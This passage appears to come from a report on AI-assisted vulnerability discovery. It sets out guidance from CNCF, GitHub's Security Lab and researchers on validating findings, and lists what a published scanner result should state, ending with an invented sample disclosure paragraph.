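The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) devote part of *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) to researchers who use AI to find and disclose vulnerabilities. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) tells finders to give their scanner the project's current threat model, which is the project's own statement of the attacks it tries to prevent. It also tells them to have agents write and test a complete proof, and to check that the proof shows a vulnerability and not just a bug. Maintainers will give low priority to reports without a proof.

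Leano and CNCF disagree mainly because Leano advises companies that scan their own code, while CNCF advises outsiders who report findings that volunteers have to check. Lbath and colleagues found little evidence about the effect of requiring proof. Two reward programmes have adopted such a rule, but nobody has measured the results.

GitHub's Security Lab does more than CNCF asks. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), lab researcher Peter Stöckli says that a person validates every finding, decides whether it is worth reporting, and then helps the maintainers fix it. He credits this process for the lab's 95% fix rate. Like AISLE's record at curl, that rate reflects the researchers' work as well as the agents'.

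Lbath and colleagues advise finders to send only confirmed reports with a proposed fix, and to publish how many targets and reports each result comes from. They describe this advice as their own deduction and have not tested it.

### What to state

The cases in this section and earlier ones suggest what a reader needs in order to interpret a published result:

- The number of candidates, how many of them someone checked, who did it and how they chose them. Anthropic's May update gives all of this except how it chose the 1,752, and the projection of 3,900 depends on that.
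- What counted as real. By curl's standards, 11% of one batch from Anthropic's scanner were vulnerabilities, but 91% described a real defect. The report should also say whether duplicates count and how many findings had a working proof.
- The results on negative controls, with a description of the controls. Neither Anthropic's update nor Leano's article has any. David and Gervais described theirs well enough for readers to discount the two pairs of identical programs.
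- Both error rates, with the number of cases and an interval for each. GPT-5.4's false positive rate of 10.1% on AWS's benchmark means little without the third of the flaws that it missed. The report should also say whether the model could have seen the known flaws in training.
- Severity before and after review. The assessors of the Glasswing findings agreed with the model's high or critical rating in only 62.4% of cases, and Agarwal's reviewers lowered eight of nine scores. A report that gives only the model's ratings will usually overstate the danger.
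- The campaigns that failed. Agarwal disclosed his first OpenSSL campaign, which produced no CVE. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and by May had sent reports to 281, but it does not say in how many of the others the model found nothing, or nothing that held up.
- The model, the harness, the settings and the date. Anthropic's November figures pool several models, so nobody can tell whether a newer model explains the higher precision. Fort's results on the fixed FreeBSD code changed sharply with the harness, and 1Password's critics objected to its use of default reasoning settings.

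All of this fits into a paragraph. For an invented scanner, it might read as follows:

> In March 2026, version 2.1 of the scanner, running on one named model at its highest reasoning setting, searched 40 projects and produced 900 candidates. Two outside reviewers assessed a random 200 and judged 150 to be real and new vulnerabilities (75%, 95% interval 68–81%). The scanner had rated 70 of those 150 high or critical, and the reviewers agreed on 41. The scanner raised 6 false alarms on 200 fixed versions of vulnerable functions (3%, interval 1–6%). It found 60 of 100 flaws published after the model's training data ended (60%, interval 50–70%). It reported nothing in 12 of the 40 projects. An earlier version searched the same projects in February, and none of the 50 findings reviewers checked was real.
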